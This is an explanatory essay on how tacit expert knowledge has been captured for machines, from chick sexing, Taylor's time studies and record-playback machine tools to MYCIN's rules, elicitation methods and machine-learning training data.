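# How tacit expert knowledge is captured and formalised in machine learning training data

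## What tacit knowledge is, and the forms in which a model can receive it

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not put, or cannot put, fully into words. For example, a mechanic hears that an engine is running badly before finding the fault, and an experienced editor knows that a paragraph is in the wrong place. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called a model, learns a task from examples, called training data, instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote. Engineers have tried for more than a century to transfer skilled people's knowledge to machines, using methods that range from stopwatch studies of factory workers to recordings of office workers' screens. Training data is now the main method.

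Sexing day-old chicks is a well-studied case of such knowledge. Egg producers want to separate the sexes soon after hatching because males eat feed and never lay, but the outward signs of sex take about a month to appear. A professional sexer holds the chick in one hand, presses open its vent under a bright lamp, looks at a pinhead-sized bump for about half a second, and drops the bird into one of two trays. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, put the working rate at 1,000 chicks an hour, with over 98% accuracy. Yet sexers report that they often have no idea how they decide. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, quotes one on a difficult bird: "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

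Learners picked up the skill with little explanation, by sexing live birds while an expert checked their answers. The five professionals whom Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed estimated that they had needed 2.4 months on average to reach 95% accuracy, and between two and six years to reach their best, at about a million birds a year. None recalled seeing a simple diagram of what to look for.

Biederman had puzzled on and off for almost twenty years over a published figure of 18 chick vents without working out how the males differed from the females. He and Shiffrar then took the figure to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part that mattered. The two researchers saw that the circled bump bulges outward in males and is flat or hollow in females, and Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. They put this on a one-page instruction sheet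 and tested it on people who knew nothing about chicks. The novices began at 60.5% correct on the 18 pictures, and those who spent about a minute with the sheet rose to 84%. Sixteen others, who took the test twice without the sheet, got slightly worse. The five professionals scored 72%.

That result has limits. The pictures showed mostly rare and difficult types, and they were still photographs, whereas a sexer with a live chick can press and release the bump and watch it change shape. Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their novices could match professionals in a hatchery, because the sheet taught nothing about handling the bird. The minute of instruction did teach the novices where to look and what to look for. That part of the skill could be put into words, though decades of training had mostly left it unsaid.

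### Why skilled people cannot say how they do it

The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the best-known statement of the idea of tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell." His example was a familiar face, which a person can pick out among a thousand without being able to say how. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he had used the examples of cycling and swimming, and argued that we know some things only by relying on them while we attend to something else. A cyclist attends to the road while relying on many small sensations of tilt, and any one of these sensations loses its meaning if the cyclist attends only to it.

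Reading gives some evidence that he was right about the reliance. Practised readers feel they take in whole words at a glance. Horsey describes experiments in which researchers asked people a question such as "Is it a flower?" and then showed them a word. People often accepted "rows", which sounds like "rose", so they must have been turning letters into sounds without noticing. Horsey concludes that chick sexers, bird-watchers and aircraft spotters also work from particular cues, even when the judgement feels like a single impression. If so, there are definite cues to find, but asking the expert is a poor way to find them.

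Experts may be unable to mark what some of their judgements are based on. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) showed 23 breast specialists 200 mammograms for half a second each and asked them to score each one from 0 (confident that it is normal) to 100 (confident that it is abnormal). They worked out how often a reader would score a cancer case above a normal one, where 0.5 is guessing. The median was about 0.81 for mammograms that contained a cancer. For earlier images of women who later developed cancer, with no visible sign of it yet, the median was about 0.56, a very small but statistically reliable effect. In earlier work that *Finding cancer in mammograms* reviews, radiologists could tell after half a second that something was wrong, but they did no better than chance when they tried to mark the spot on a blank outline.

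In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle separated knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case, and attacked the view that acting intelligently means consulting a stored truth and then applying it. His main argument is a regress, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in its *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*. Following a recipe, a map or a rule is itself something a person can do well or badly, and learns by practice. If every intelligent act needed a rule behind it, applying that rule would need a further rule, and so on without end, so there must be some skill that does not consist in following rules. Ryle's view was accepted for decades, until Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. *Knowing how to* (Navarro, 2021) describes the dispute as unresolved, with several positions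 on each side.

The regress matters more for getting skill into machines than the outcome of that dispute does. Novices read on the chick-sexing sheet that male genitals look "round and fullish like a ball or watermelon". The sheet worked in a minute because they already knew how to see roundness in a murky photograph. Nobody had told them how to do that, and probably nobody could have. Using a written rule depends on the reader's skill, and a computer in 1987 had no such skill.

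### Relational, somatic and collective

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, sorted tacit knowledge in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) by the reason it stays unsaid.

Relational tacit knowledge could be told to others but has not been. The holder may be keeping it secret, nobody may have asked, or the holder may not realise what the other person doesn't know. The shape of the male chick's bump was largely knowledge of this kind. Some sexers described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but this description had not been included in training.

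Somatic tacit knowledge consists of what a particular body and brain can do, with balancing on a bicycle as the standard example. Even if scientists one day describe it completely, the description will be of little use to someone learning to ride. Kneading dough is similar. When the Japanese firm Matsushita began to develop a home bread-maker in 1985, a software developer named Ikuko Tanaka apprenticed herself to a hotel's head baker. After imitating him for a while, she noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. Engineers needed another year of trials to get a machine to do the same.

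Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person acquires it by taking part in that community's life. A cyclist can balance anywhere, but riding in a particular city's traffic also requires a sense of what its drivers expect and tolerate. The rules of a living language are also collective tacit knowledge, including the sense of when a remark is blunt and when it is rude. Collins held that we do not know how to make this kind of knowledge explicit and cannot imagine how we would. It also changes as the community changes, so any record of it reflects a particular time and place.

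A single job usually mixes all three. The chick sexer recognises the shape of the bump, knows how hard to press with the thumbs, and has a feel for what the hatchery will accept when a chick's sex is unclear.

Collins argues that the physics of cycling, an example of somatic tacit knowledge, can be explained in principle, but that people cannot compute fast enough to use it. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) objects that speed and quantity are irrelevant. It argues that separate if-then rules have the wrong structure for a skill like cycling, in which every quantity varies continuously with every other. Lean alters steering, steering alters speed, and speed alters lean. This seems right about if-then rules, but it is a weaker objection to Collins, since an equation is also an explicit statement and can handle continuous quantities. The objection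 does apply to the AI research of the 1970s and 1980s, when researchers who interviewed experts mostly wrote if-then rules.

### How learning from examples gets round the problem

The economist David Autor gave this difficulty its usual name in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). A conventional program does only what its programmer has spelled out, so computers took over tasks with a procedure that somebody could state, such as routine clerical work and repetitive production. They made much less headway with tasks that people perform well but cannot explain how they do. Autor found that these tasks included persuasion, judgement and invention in better-paid jobs and cleaning or driving in worse-paid ones, while the middle of the labour market shrank. A column in Communications of the ACM describes the same pattern in AI, where systems could play chess and reason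 formally long before they could recognise a face, roughly the reverse of the order in which a baby learns.

Learning from examples removes the need to state the procedure. To a computer, a photograph of a chick is a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each point. A model is a long formula that turns those numbers into an answer, and the formula contains adjustable numbers of its own, called parameters, often millions of them. At the start they are more or less random. Someone feeds in a photograph, and the formula returns, say, a probability of 0.6 that the bird is male. A sexer has already marked this bird as male. The training program now computes an error, commonly the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer: 0.51 in this case, and only 0.11 if the model had returned 0.9. For each parameter *w* it then works out the slope of the error,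 meaning how much the error would rise if *w* went up slightly, and takes a small step the other way:

new *w* = old *w* − (step size × slope)

The process then repeats with the next photograph. After many passes through the photographs, the formula gives mostly right answers, even for birds that were not among them. No one has written down a rule about bumps. The sexers' apprentices learned in much the same way, by guessing, being corrected and moving on to another bird.

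In *SAG-YOLO*, Chang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a system of this sort for a breed in which the wing feathers show the sex. Experienced workers at a breeding company sexed 389 chicks, and the researchers filmed each chick and cut the films into still images. They used 4,209 images as the training set, from which the model's parameters are adjusted, and held back 1,103 as the test set, which shows how the model does on new cases. All the images of any one chick went into the same set, so the model could not score well on the test by recognising a bird from the training set. On video, it correctly sexed every female and 96.25% of the males.

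In this breed, the primary wing feathers are longer than the feathers that cover them in females, and about equal to them in males. That rule is easy to state, but no programmer can easily state how to find a wing feather on a black chick in a blurred frame with the wing half open. This is Ryle's regress again, because applying the rule takes a skill that is itself hard to put into rules. The model learned that skill from examples, in the form of boxes that people had drawn around the feathers.

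The workers' verdict served here as the reference label, the answer that counts as correct when a model is trained or tested, so a model's score measures its agreement with those workers. Hatchery sexers who disagree over a bird can cut it open and look, but much expert judgement has no such independent check. Whether an essay is good or a contract clause is risky can usually be checked only against another expert's opinion. A model that judges better than the experts who labelled its data will then score lower for disagreeing with them, even when it is right.

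Machine learning has therefore shifted the obstacle that Autor described more than it has removed it. Nobody has to state the rule, but somebody has to produce the examples, and a model can learn only from what they contain. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Using Machine Vision to Realize Semi-Automatic Sex Recognition of Chicks*, trained a model on video of the vent and reached about 91% accuracy. The video recorded what the sexer sees, but not the hand skill needed to pick up the chick and open the vent without injuring it, which a person still has to do.

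Examples can also be an inefficient way to convey knowledge that people can already put into words. The *Communications of the ACM* column criticises companies that turn their written operating procedures into data so that a model can learn them back, and compares this to a new employee who refuses to be told the procedures and insists on working them out by watching. Recent work also goes in the other direction, from examples to words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models, given enough examples of experts' behaviour, put the knowledge behind it into words better than the experts did.

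### What the data records

Developers of a large language model, the kind that reads and produces text, first train it on an enormous body of writing. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it is there that much of the data made by experts comes in. A lawyer who reviews contracts could supply knowledge in any of these forms:

- Text that people have already written records what its authors thought worth telling their readers, as in a handbook on drafting.
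- A label records the answer that a person attaches to an example, such as "risky" beside a clause.
- A demonstration records a person doing the task, here the lawyer's own redraft of the clause, for a model to imitate.
- A preference comparison records which of two or more outputs a person thinks better, with or without a reason.
- A rubric records the criteria by which a person would grade an answer, written out and weighted: so many points for a cap on liability, so many for plain wording.
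- A work trace records what the work leaves behind or what a recorder picks up along the way, including clicks, screens, messages, documents and movements.

Experts have to put what they know how to do into words when they write a rubric or a handbook, but they only have to make a judgement when they provide a label or a comparison. A work trace may not require even that, since it can be recorded while they carry on working.

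Each of these forms, even the simplest label, carries only part of the expertise. The label "male" records a chick sexer's decision but not how the sexer held the bird. It also omits how sexers check their own work. All the sexers whom Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed had taught themselves not to use doubtful birds to even up a tray that had far more of one sex than the other. If they mistrusted the result, they sorted the whole tray again. Nor does the label always record what the sexer believed. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each bird correctly sexed and charged 35 cents for each mistake, and sexers could hide possible mistakes by putting ambiguous chicks in with the males, so some chicks were classed as male because the sexer could not tell their sex.

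## Time studies and recorded machine tools, 1900–1960

Pay affected what machinists let their employers see, just as it affected the chick sexers' labels. When Frederick Winslow Taylor became a gang boss at the Midvale Steel Company in Philadelphia, around 1880, the lathe workers had agreed among themselves to turn out about a third of what he considered a good day's work. They were paid by the piece, and they expected the company to cut the rate once it learned how fast they could work. Taylor had run a lathe there himself, and when friends among the men asked his advice, he admitted that he would hold back too in their place.

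Three years of dismissals, fines and price cuts doubled the output of many machines, but Taylor hated working this way. He decided that the main obstacle was how little managers knew about the work. Taylor (1911), in *The Principles of Scientific Management*, estimated that the men under him together had ten times his knowledge and skill. They had learned by word of mouth or "almost unconsciously", by watching others, and almost nobody had written the knowledge down. He called this "traditional knowledge" the "principal asset or possession of every tradesman". Under his system, which he called scientific management, managers would collect this knowledge and reduce it to "rules, laws, and formulae".

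Some of the men's knowledge was tacit only in Collins's relational sense, since they knew how fast a job could go and kept quiet about it. They probably could not have explained other parts, such as the exact order of their movements, even if they had wanted to. Timing and watching a man at work did not depend on his account of the work, although he could still slow down if he noticed the stopwatch.

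### From the worker's hands to the instruction card

A time study began with 10 or 15 men especially good at a job, preferably from different firms in different parts of the country. An observer listed each man's elementary movements and tools, and timed every movement with a stopwatch. He then removed the slow and useless movements and combined the quickest ones, with the best tools, into a single series. That series became the standard method until someone found a quicker one.

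The standard could therefore be a method that none of the 15 men had ever used. Assembling it this way assumes that the best way to do one step does not depend on how the worker did the previous one. That is reasonable for carrying and stacking, but less so for kneading dough, where twisting and stretching happen together.

Workers got the method back as written instructions. In a planning room away from the machines, one specialist chose the cutting tools and speeds, another worked out the movements for setting up the job, and a third set the times. Their decisions went onto one instruction card, and a man who finished the task correctly within the set time earned a bonus. Taylor found that many workers paid little attention to the cards. He replaced the single foreman with eight specialised ones, who explained the instructions and demonstrated the job where necessary. He blamed human nature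 for the neglect, but the demonstrations suggest that the cards left out part of the method.

Taylor's most elaborate research hardly drew on workers' knowledge at all. A machinist cutting metal has to choose a cutting speed and a feed, which is how far the tool advances with each turn or stroke. Over 26 years Taylor and his colleagues recorded between 30,000 and 50,000 experiments on twelve variables that affect the choice, including the hardness of the metal and the shape of the tool. One of their formulas was

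*V* = 90 / *T*^(1/8)

where *V* is the cutting speed and *T* is how long the tool must last before someone regrinds it. If the tool has to last only 20 minutes instead of 90, the machinist can cut about 1.2 times as fast. A mathematician needed between two and six hours to solve the full problem with all twelve variables. The team eventually built a slide rule with which a mechanic who knew no mathematics could solve it in under half a minute.

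In one demonstration, Taylor's team took over a lathe that a good mechanic had run for 10 to 12 years, making the same few parts, and finished those parts between two and a half and nine times as fast. Taylor took this as proof that science beats rule of thumb, but the team had also changed the pulleys that drove the lathe and reshaped the cutting tools, which the mechanic had no authority to do. The slide rule contained experimental results that neither he nor anyone else in the shop had known, rather than his own knowledge. The demonstration is therefore evidence that experiment can outdo craft judgement on a measurable question, but we learn little from it about capturing that judgement.

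### The walkout at Watertown

In June 1909 Carl Barth, one of Taylor's associates, began to install the system at the Watertown Arsenal, a US Army factory in Massachusetts. According to *Scientific Management* (Drury, 1915), the timekeepers set the time allowed for a job by adding two-thirds to its stopwatch time, and a worker earned half a minute's extra pay for every minute he saved. If the stopwatch time was 30 minutes, the allowance was 50, and a man who finished in 30 received ten minutes' extra pay.

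When managers tried to bring the bonus into the foundry in the summer of 1911, all the foundry workers walked out. They came back within days, but the House of Representatives set up a special committee that August. Its hearings ran from October 1911 to February 1912 and were printed in three volumes as *The Taylor and other systems of shop management*. Taylor told the committee that there had been no strike under his system in the thirty years to 1911. In *Report favoring H. 25305*, committee member Wilson backed a bill to ban stopwatch studies of government employees. Most of the Watertown workers petitioned against the system in 1913, and in March 1915 Congress barred the use of Army and Navy funds for time studies or bonuses.

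The Army had good figures to counter the petition. General Crozier, its chief of ordnance, compared about sixty jobs done under both systems and found that output per man had risen to about two and a half times the old level. Machinists on bonus jobs earned 24% more than their day rate, and Crozier said that nobody had lost his job over the change. Pay had risen much less than output, but the unions objected to more than how the gains were divided. Drury, who was mostly sympathetic to Taylor, thought the system would weaken the bond that shared trade secrets created among craftsmen. He also noted testimony that low-paid men at the Bethlehem Steel Company did 95% of the rough machine work under expert guidance.

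John Frey of the Molders' Union made the argument about knowledge most directly, in a 1916 article that *Industrial Revolution and Wages* quotes. He thought machinery harmed craftsmen less than employers did by collecting their scattered knowledge and "doling it out again only in the form of minute instructions". Frey and Taylor described nearly the same process but disagreed about whether the workers lost anything by it. Hoxie (1916), in *Why Organized Labor Opposes Scientific Management*, attributed the opposition to the unions' need for fixed, uniform conditions, which scientific management undermined by constantly changing methods.

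### Recording the machinist

An instruction card requires somebody to put the method into words. In the 1940s several inventors found a way to skip that step for machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts to shape. In their method, called record-playback, a machinist made one part by hand while a recorder stored the machine's movements on tape. The tape could then drive the machine through the same movements to make more parts. *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011), first published in 1984, is the fullest history of record-playback.

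In 1947, Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, two young engineers at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated a working system that recorded a machine tool's movements on magnetic tape and played them back. Electrical devices turned the position of each moving part into a signal, which the recorder stored on its own track. The difference in timing between that signal and a reference signal gave the part's position, so the machine still cut the right shape if the tape stretched in damp weather. During playback, motors moved the machine to match the signals to within a thousandth of an inch. The engineers saw that they could edit the tape to remove pauses in which the machinist measured the part or consulted the drawing. They also planned to record slowly for accuracy and play back faster.

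The content of such a recording depends on what the recorder measures. Noble compares it to the player piano. Early paper rolls stored which keys a pianist struck but not how, so the playback lacked phrasing. By the 1920s, better machines also recorded the hammers and pedals, and leading pianists vouched for the results. The GE tape recorded the tool's path and speed. Peaslee pointed out that it also captured adjustments a machinist makes without thinking, such as small corrections for tool wear.

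The tape recorded those corrections but not the reasons for them. A machinist makes a correction because of something he sees, hears or feels, but the machine repeats it at the same point in every part, whether or not the tool has worn in the same way. A harder piece of metal, a change in temperature or an uneven casting would need corrections that are not on the tape. According to Noble, most of the developers did not foresee this problem and expected unskilled operators simply to load and unload the machine. Programs that learn by imitating recorded behaviour later ran into the same problem.

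GE never found out how much of a first-rate machinist's skill could be captured on tape. The company employed some of the most skilled machinists in the world, but its engineers did the cutting for the recordings themselves, in a laboratory, and did not tell the union about the project. Their demonstrations showed only that a machine could repeat a path accurately.

### Writing the movements instead

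In numerical control, a programmer uses the drawing of a part to work out every movement the machine must make, writes the movements down as numbers, and puts them on a tape that controls the machine. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the method for the US Air Force from 1949. Planning every movement in advance was slow and expensive, and the programmer then had to test the tape on the machine to find mistakes. With record-playback, the machinist could correct mistakes while making the first part.

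Numerical programming was not limited to movements a machinist could make by hand. Aircraft designers wanted shapes that required a machine to move in five directions at once, and no machinist could produce such a path to record. But a numerical program fixed the movements in advance, just as a recording did, so it was no better at dealing with a worn tool.

Numerical control won out over record-playback. GE accepted a numerical control order worth several million dollars and, according to Holmes's superior, Harry Palmer, did not push record-playback after 1949. Noble argues that the choice depended mainly on who would control the work. A machinist who makes the tape also decides the speed and the number of cuts, and therefore the output, whereas a programmer works in an office under management. Earl Troup, of GE's industrial applications group, told Noble that numerical control shifted control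 to management, and added, "why shouldn't we have control over it?" Orrin Livingston, a consulting engineer on the project, told him that with numerical control there was no need to "get your hands dirty, or argue". The project had begun in the year of a bitter strike, which the union won.

Other engineers gave Noble technical reasons. Recording and playback each introduced small errors that added up, and aircraft makers at the time wanted far more accuracy than any machine could deliver. Visitors disliked the two hundred or so electronic valves, and Holmes said that GE stopped paying for the project before he could fix the faults they pointed out. GE also showed the system mainly to firms that built machine tools, not to the workshops that might have wanted it. Palmer thought that only the Air Force could push the builders into something so new, and the Air Force wanted difficult shapes.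 According to lecture notes on Noble's essay *Social Choice in Machine Design*, the military spent $62 million developing numerical control. On this account, numerical control won because the Air Force, its one rich customer, needed parts that recording could not produce.

Noble answers that machinists could already make more than 90% of metal parts by hand, so the Air Force's needs cannot explain why industry in general dropped the cheaper method. He also points to Eric Leaver, a Canadian engineer whose firm had $10,000 in capital. Leaver built a record-playback lathe in 1947 and had rejected numerical tape as too expensive and complex.

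The two explanations are compatible, and Noble lists the Air Force's specifications among the causes. Military money is a good explanation for why numerical control was developed so far and so early. Troup and Livingston show that managers welcomed the control it gave them, but they were speaking long afterwards, and their remarks cannot establish that GE would have kept record-playback if accuracy and money had favoured it. The Air Force records that might have helped no longer existed when Noble began his research. He concedes that he can only speculate about what workers would have gained from record-playback. Its promoters also meant to save on skilled labour. Palmer called it a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", meaning that a factory could get by with fewer of them.

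### Did work in general lose its skill?

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman used Taylor's planning room as the model for a theory of all modern work. He argued that employers under capitalism separate the planning of work from its execution. Managers first learn what the workers know, then take over the planning and leave the workers with simple tasks that lower-paid workers can do. This argument, known as the deskilling thesis, closely fits Taylor's stated aims. It also fits the aircraft plants, where one group programmed the machines and another tended them.

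The thesis is weaker as a general law. Kuttner and Fallows both objected to it in the letters pages of the *New York Review of Books*, where Fallows had reviewed Noble's book. Kuttner, who had a stake in the matter because he ran a tool-and-die systems company, wrote that the big aerospace plants accounted for fewer than 10% of numerical control installations. Most were in job shops, small firms that make parts to order, where he saw the opposite of deskilling. Fallows admired Noble's history but was far less persuaded by the claim that automation almost inevitably deskills workers.

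As early as 1915, Drury saw that Taylor's system shifted skill to other jobs as well as eliminating it from some. Less skilled men could do work that had once needed a craftsman, but the system also needed planners and specialist foremen, often promoted from the shop floor. Autor's later findings on computers do not show a uniform decline in skill either.

Who writes the program seems to matter more than whether the machine is automatic. In a 1968 British study cited by Noble, Erik Christenson, a consultant to the Trades Union Congress, found that machinists kept control of the work and their old rates of pay only where they programmed the machines by hand. His examples included six record-playback machines. He did not expect the arrangement to last, because most firms wanted the planning department to make those decisions.

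## Interviewing experts to write rules, 1965–1990

From 1965 a group at Stanford University tried to write down how specialists reach their conclusions, which was harder than writing down every movement of a machine, as numerical control required. The group's first program, DENDRAL, worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory instrument readings. It was an early expert system, a program that gives advice in a narrow field by applying knowledge obtained from specialists, usually as if-then rules.

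In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) looked back on a decade of this work, which he had helped to start. He concluded that a program's performance depends mainly on how much specialist knowledge it contains, and very little on how cleverly it reasons. Much of that knowledge was missing from textbooks, and experts could not just recite it. He wrote that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", which is close to Polanyi's view. But Feigenbaum was more hopeful than Polanyi. He thought a second person, whom he called a knowledge engineer, could uncover the knowledge by working through many specific problems with the expert.

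### How MYCIN got its rules

MYCIN, the best-documented expert system, advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and later for meningitis. Edward Shortliffe began it at Stanford in the early 1970s, with two physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, as its first experts. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collects nearly a decade of the project's experiments.

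The engineer and the specialist began by agreeing which facts about a patient mattered and what to call them. They then repeated a cycle that *Knowledge Engineering* describes. The specialist told the engineer which rule to add or change. The engineer entered the change and reran old cases to see whether it had made the program's advice on them worse. If it had, they discussed the problem and revised the rule. If not, the specialist tried new cases until the program made a mistake, which led to the next change. Shortliffe reports in *Details of the Consultation System* that MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

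Rule 85, slightly reworded, is typical:

> IF the culture came from the patient's blood,
> and the organism is gram-negative (it turns pink in a standard staining test),
> and the organism is rod-shaped,
> and the patient has weakened defences against infection,
> THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.6) for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

The rule includes the number because the specialists rarely thought such findings proved anything. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the book, they used phrases such as "lends credence to". The program therefore prompted for a number from 1 to 10 with each new rule and stored it as a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

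Several rules often supported the same conclusion. If one rule gave it a certainty of *x* and another gave it *y*, both above zero, MYCIN combined them as

*x* + *y* × (1 − *x*)

Suppose Rule 85 gives *Pseudomonas* a certainty of 0.6 and a second rule gives it 0.5. The first rule leaves the conclusion 0.4 short of full certainty, and the second closes half of that gap, so the combined value is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The order of the rules does not affect the result.

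The formula treats each piece of evidence as if its weight did not depend on the others. In a 1976 memo about whether to carry an umbrella, William Clancey, a student on the project, showed how this can fail. In his example, heavy clouds and a forecast of a 20% chance of rain each count slightly in favour of rain (0.1), while summer counts strongly against it (−0.9). MYCIN's method at the time combined these into −0.71. Clancey's own answer was 0.5, because clouds and a forecast of rain mean much more in summer, when both are unusual. An expert who weighs findings together like this knows something that separate rules leave out, even if each rule is correct by itself.

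The numbers also combined how likely an organism was with how dangerous it was. In burned patients, *Pseudomonas* got extra weight because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. Victor Yu, the physician who wrote the meningitis rules, frequently had trouble choosing the numbers. He settled on steps of 0.05, and a colleague doubted that medicine was exact enough for such fine distinctions.

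The exact values mattered little for treatment. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper rounded every certainty factor to 0, 0.5 or 1 and reran ten meningitis cases. MYCIN's list of likely organisms changed in nine of them, but the drugs it recommended changed in only three, because one drug often works against many organisms. A good prescription from MYCIN is therefore weak evidence that its rules captured how sure the specialists were.

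### The blinded test of 1979

An earlier evaluation of MYCIN had been hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the computer. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, describes the 1979 test, for which a physician unfamiliar with the program's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers also included the treatment each patient had actually received.

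Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that one prescriber was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist considered it equivalent to his own choice or a reasonable alternative to it.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to most raters (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable infection |
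|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists (average) | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, with 52 acceptable ratings out of 80, and the best faculty member received 50. With ten cases, that supports the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the specialists, but not that it was better. Yu and his co-authors attributed its performance partly to thoroughness. The program never overlooked a rare disease once somebody had entered it, and it used small clues, such as the week of headaches that pointed to tuberculosis in one patient.

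The raters also disagreed among themselves. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, as did four of the raters. The other four preferred to add a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. Because the test measured agreement with experts who were divided, no prescriber could have satisfied them all.

Both MYCIN and the doctors worked from a summary. Someone else had already examined the patient, noticed what was unusual and decided what to write down, so the test did not cover those skills. MYCIN never went into routine clinical use.

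### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Feigenbaum called acquiring specialist knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building useful systems. *Knowledge Engineering* gives some of the reasons. The engineer knows far less about the subject than the expert, and the words experts use with a novice are probably too crude for solving hard problems. The Stanford group had hoped that experts could add rules one at a time without studying the rest. In practice, some experts needed to see similar rules before choosing a certainty factor, and they sometimes had to understand how the program would use the new rule.

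One remedy was a program called TEIRESIAS. When experts disagreed with MYCIN's diagnosis, TEIRESIAS led them back through the reasoning to the rule at fault and helped them correct it. Its designers considered the experiment a success, but the specialists who worked with them never used the whole program routinely. Other researchers avoided interviews by having programs derive rules from recorded cases.

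In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, d'Agapeyeff wrote from a company's experience that getting knowledge out of an expert may be fairly simple, difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the person and the expertise. PUFF, which interprets lung function tests, was probably an easy case, since an instrument had already turned the patient's breathing into numbers. Feigenbaum's group built it in under 50 hours with one expert. They drew 55 rules from 100 cases, and on 150 new cases PUFF agreed with the expert about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and how close a match they required.

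Getting knowledge out of experts, which researchers call elicitation, soon had a large literature. Hoffman and Shadbolt's *Eliciting knowledge from experts* (1995) sorts the techniques into analysing the expert's usual tasks, interviewing, and setting artificial tasks that reveal reasoning without asking about it directly. Three methods were especially influential.

In thinking aloud, the expert works on a problem and says whatever comes to mind, while the engineer notes which facts come up and in what order. This suits slow, deliberate work such as planning a treatment. It is much less useful for a judgement like the radiologists' half-second impression of a mammogram, which is over before they can say anything.

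The repertory grid, a method from the psychologist George Kelly, asks an expert to make a series of comparisons instead of asking "How do you decide?" An engineer might name three kinds of meningitis and ask a doctor how two of them are alike and different from the third. The doctor might answer that the bacterial and viral kinds develop within days and the tuberculous kind over weeks. Speed of onset then becomes a scale, and the doctor rates every other disease on it. Further comparisons add more scales. If two diseases end up with nearly identical ratings, the engineer asks what else separates them. By 1984 a program could conduct such an interview without an engineer and produce a first prototype in about two hours. A grid brings out distinctions that an expert may never have put into words, but it does not show when the expert uses each one.

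Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for reconstructing the decisions in a piece of work. Gary Klein and his colleagues developed one version in the 1980s by interviewing fire commanders. In it, the expert recounts a single difficult incident, and the interviewer then goes back over it several times, asking what the expert noticed, what other options there were and what a beginner would have got wrong. The expert has something more definite to report when remembering a real fire than when stating general principles.

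### What experts leave out or get wrong

An interview helps only if people have some access to their own reasoning. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gathered evidence that people lack this access. In one experiment, passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked directly.

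Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their judgements using common ideas about what would be a sensible reason, without having observed their own thinking. In several of their studies, outsiders guessing at the participants' reasons gave much the same answers as the participants. An expert's explanation could therefore be wrong even if it sounded right to colleagues.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of such reports depends on what the researcher asks. People can report fairly accurately what they are attending to while they work, but they start to theorise when asked afterwards why they did something. This is a good argument for having experts think aloud instead of interviewing them in the ordinary way. Thinking aloud still misses anything the expert never attends to, as with the chick sexers who had no idea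 how they decided.

Experts also leave things out, and researchers in surgical training have measured how much. Sullivan, Yates and colleagues (2014) filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency operation to open a patient's airway. They compared the lessons with a full list of steps compiled from cognitive task analysis interviews with these surgeons and three others. On average the teachers left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In the interviews, the surgeons described 44% of all the steps unaided and 66% after the interviewer's questions. In a study by Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), surgeons describing from memory how to place a temporary tube in a damaged artery omitted nearly 70% of the decisions.

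These studies are small, and the full list contains only steps that at least one surgeon described. It leaves out any step that all six omitted, so the true share of omissions could be higher. Surgeons seem to omit decisions more often than actions, which is a problem for rule-writing because an if-then rule records a decision. Experts who now write rubrics for grading a model's answers face the same difficulty.

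### Do experts follow rules at all?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought better interviews would not help, because experts have no rules to report. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart argued that beginners follow rules but stop relying on them as they improve. In their account, an expert sees a situation as similar to earlier ones and responds without working anything out. When an engineer insists on rules, the expert gives the ones beginners learn.

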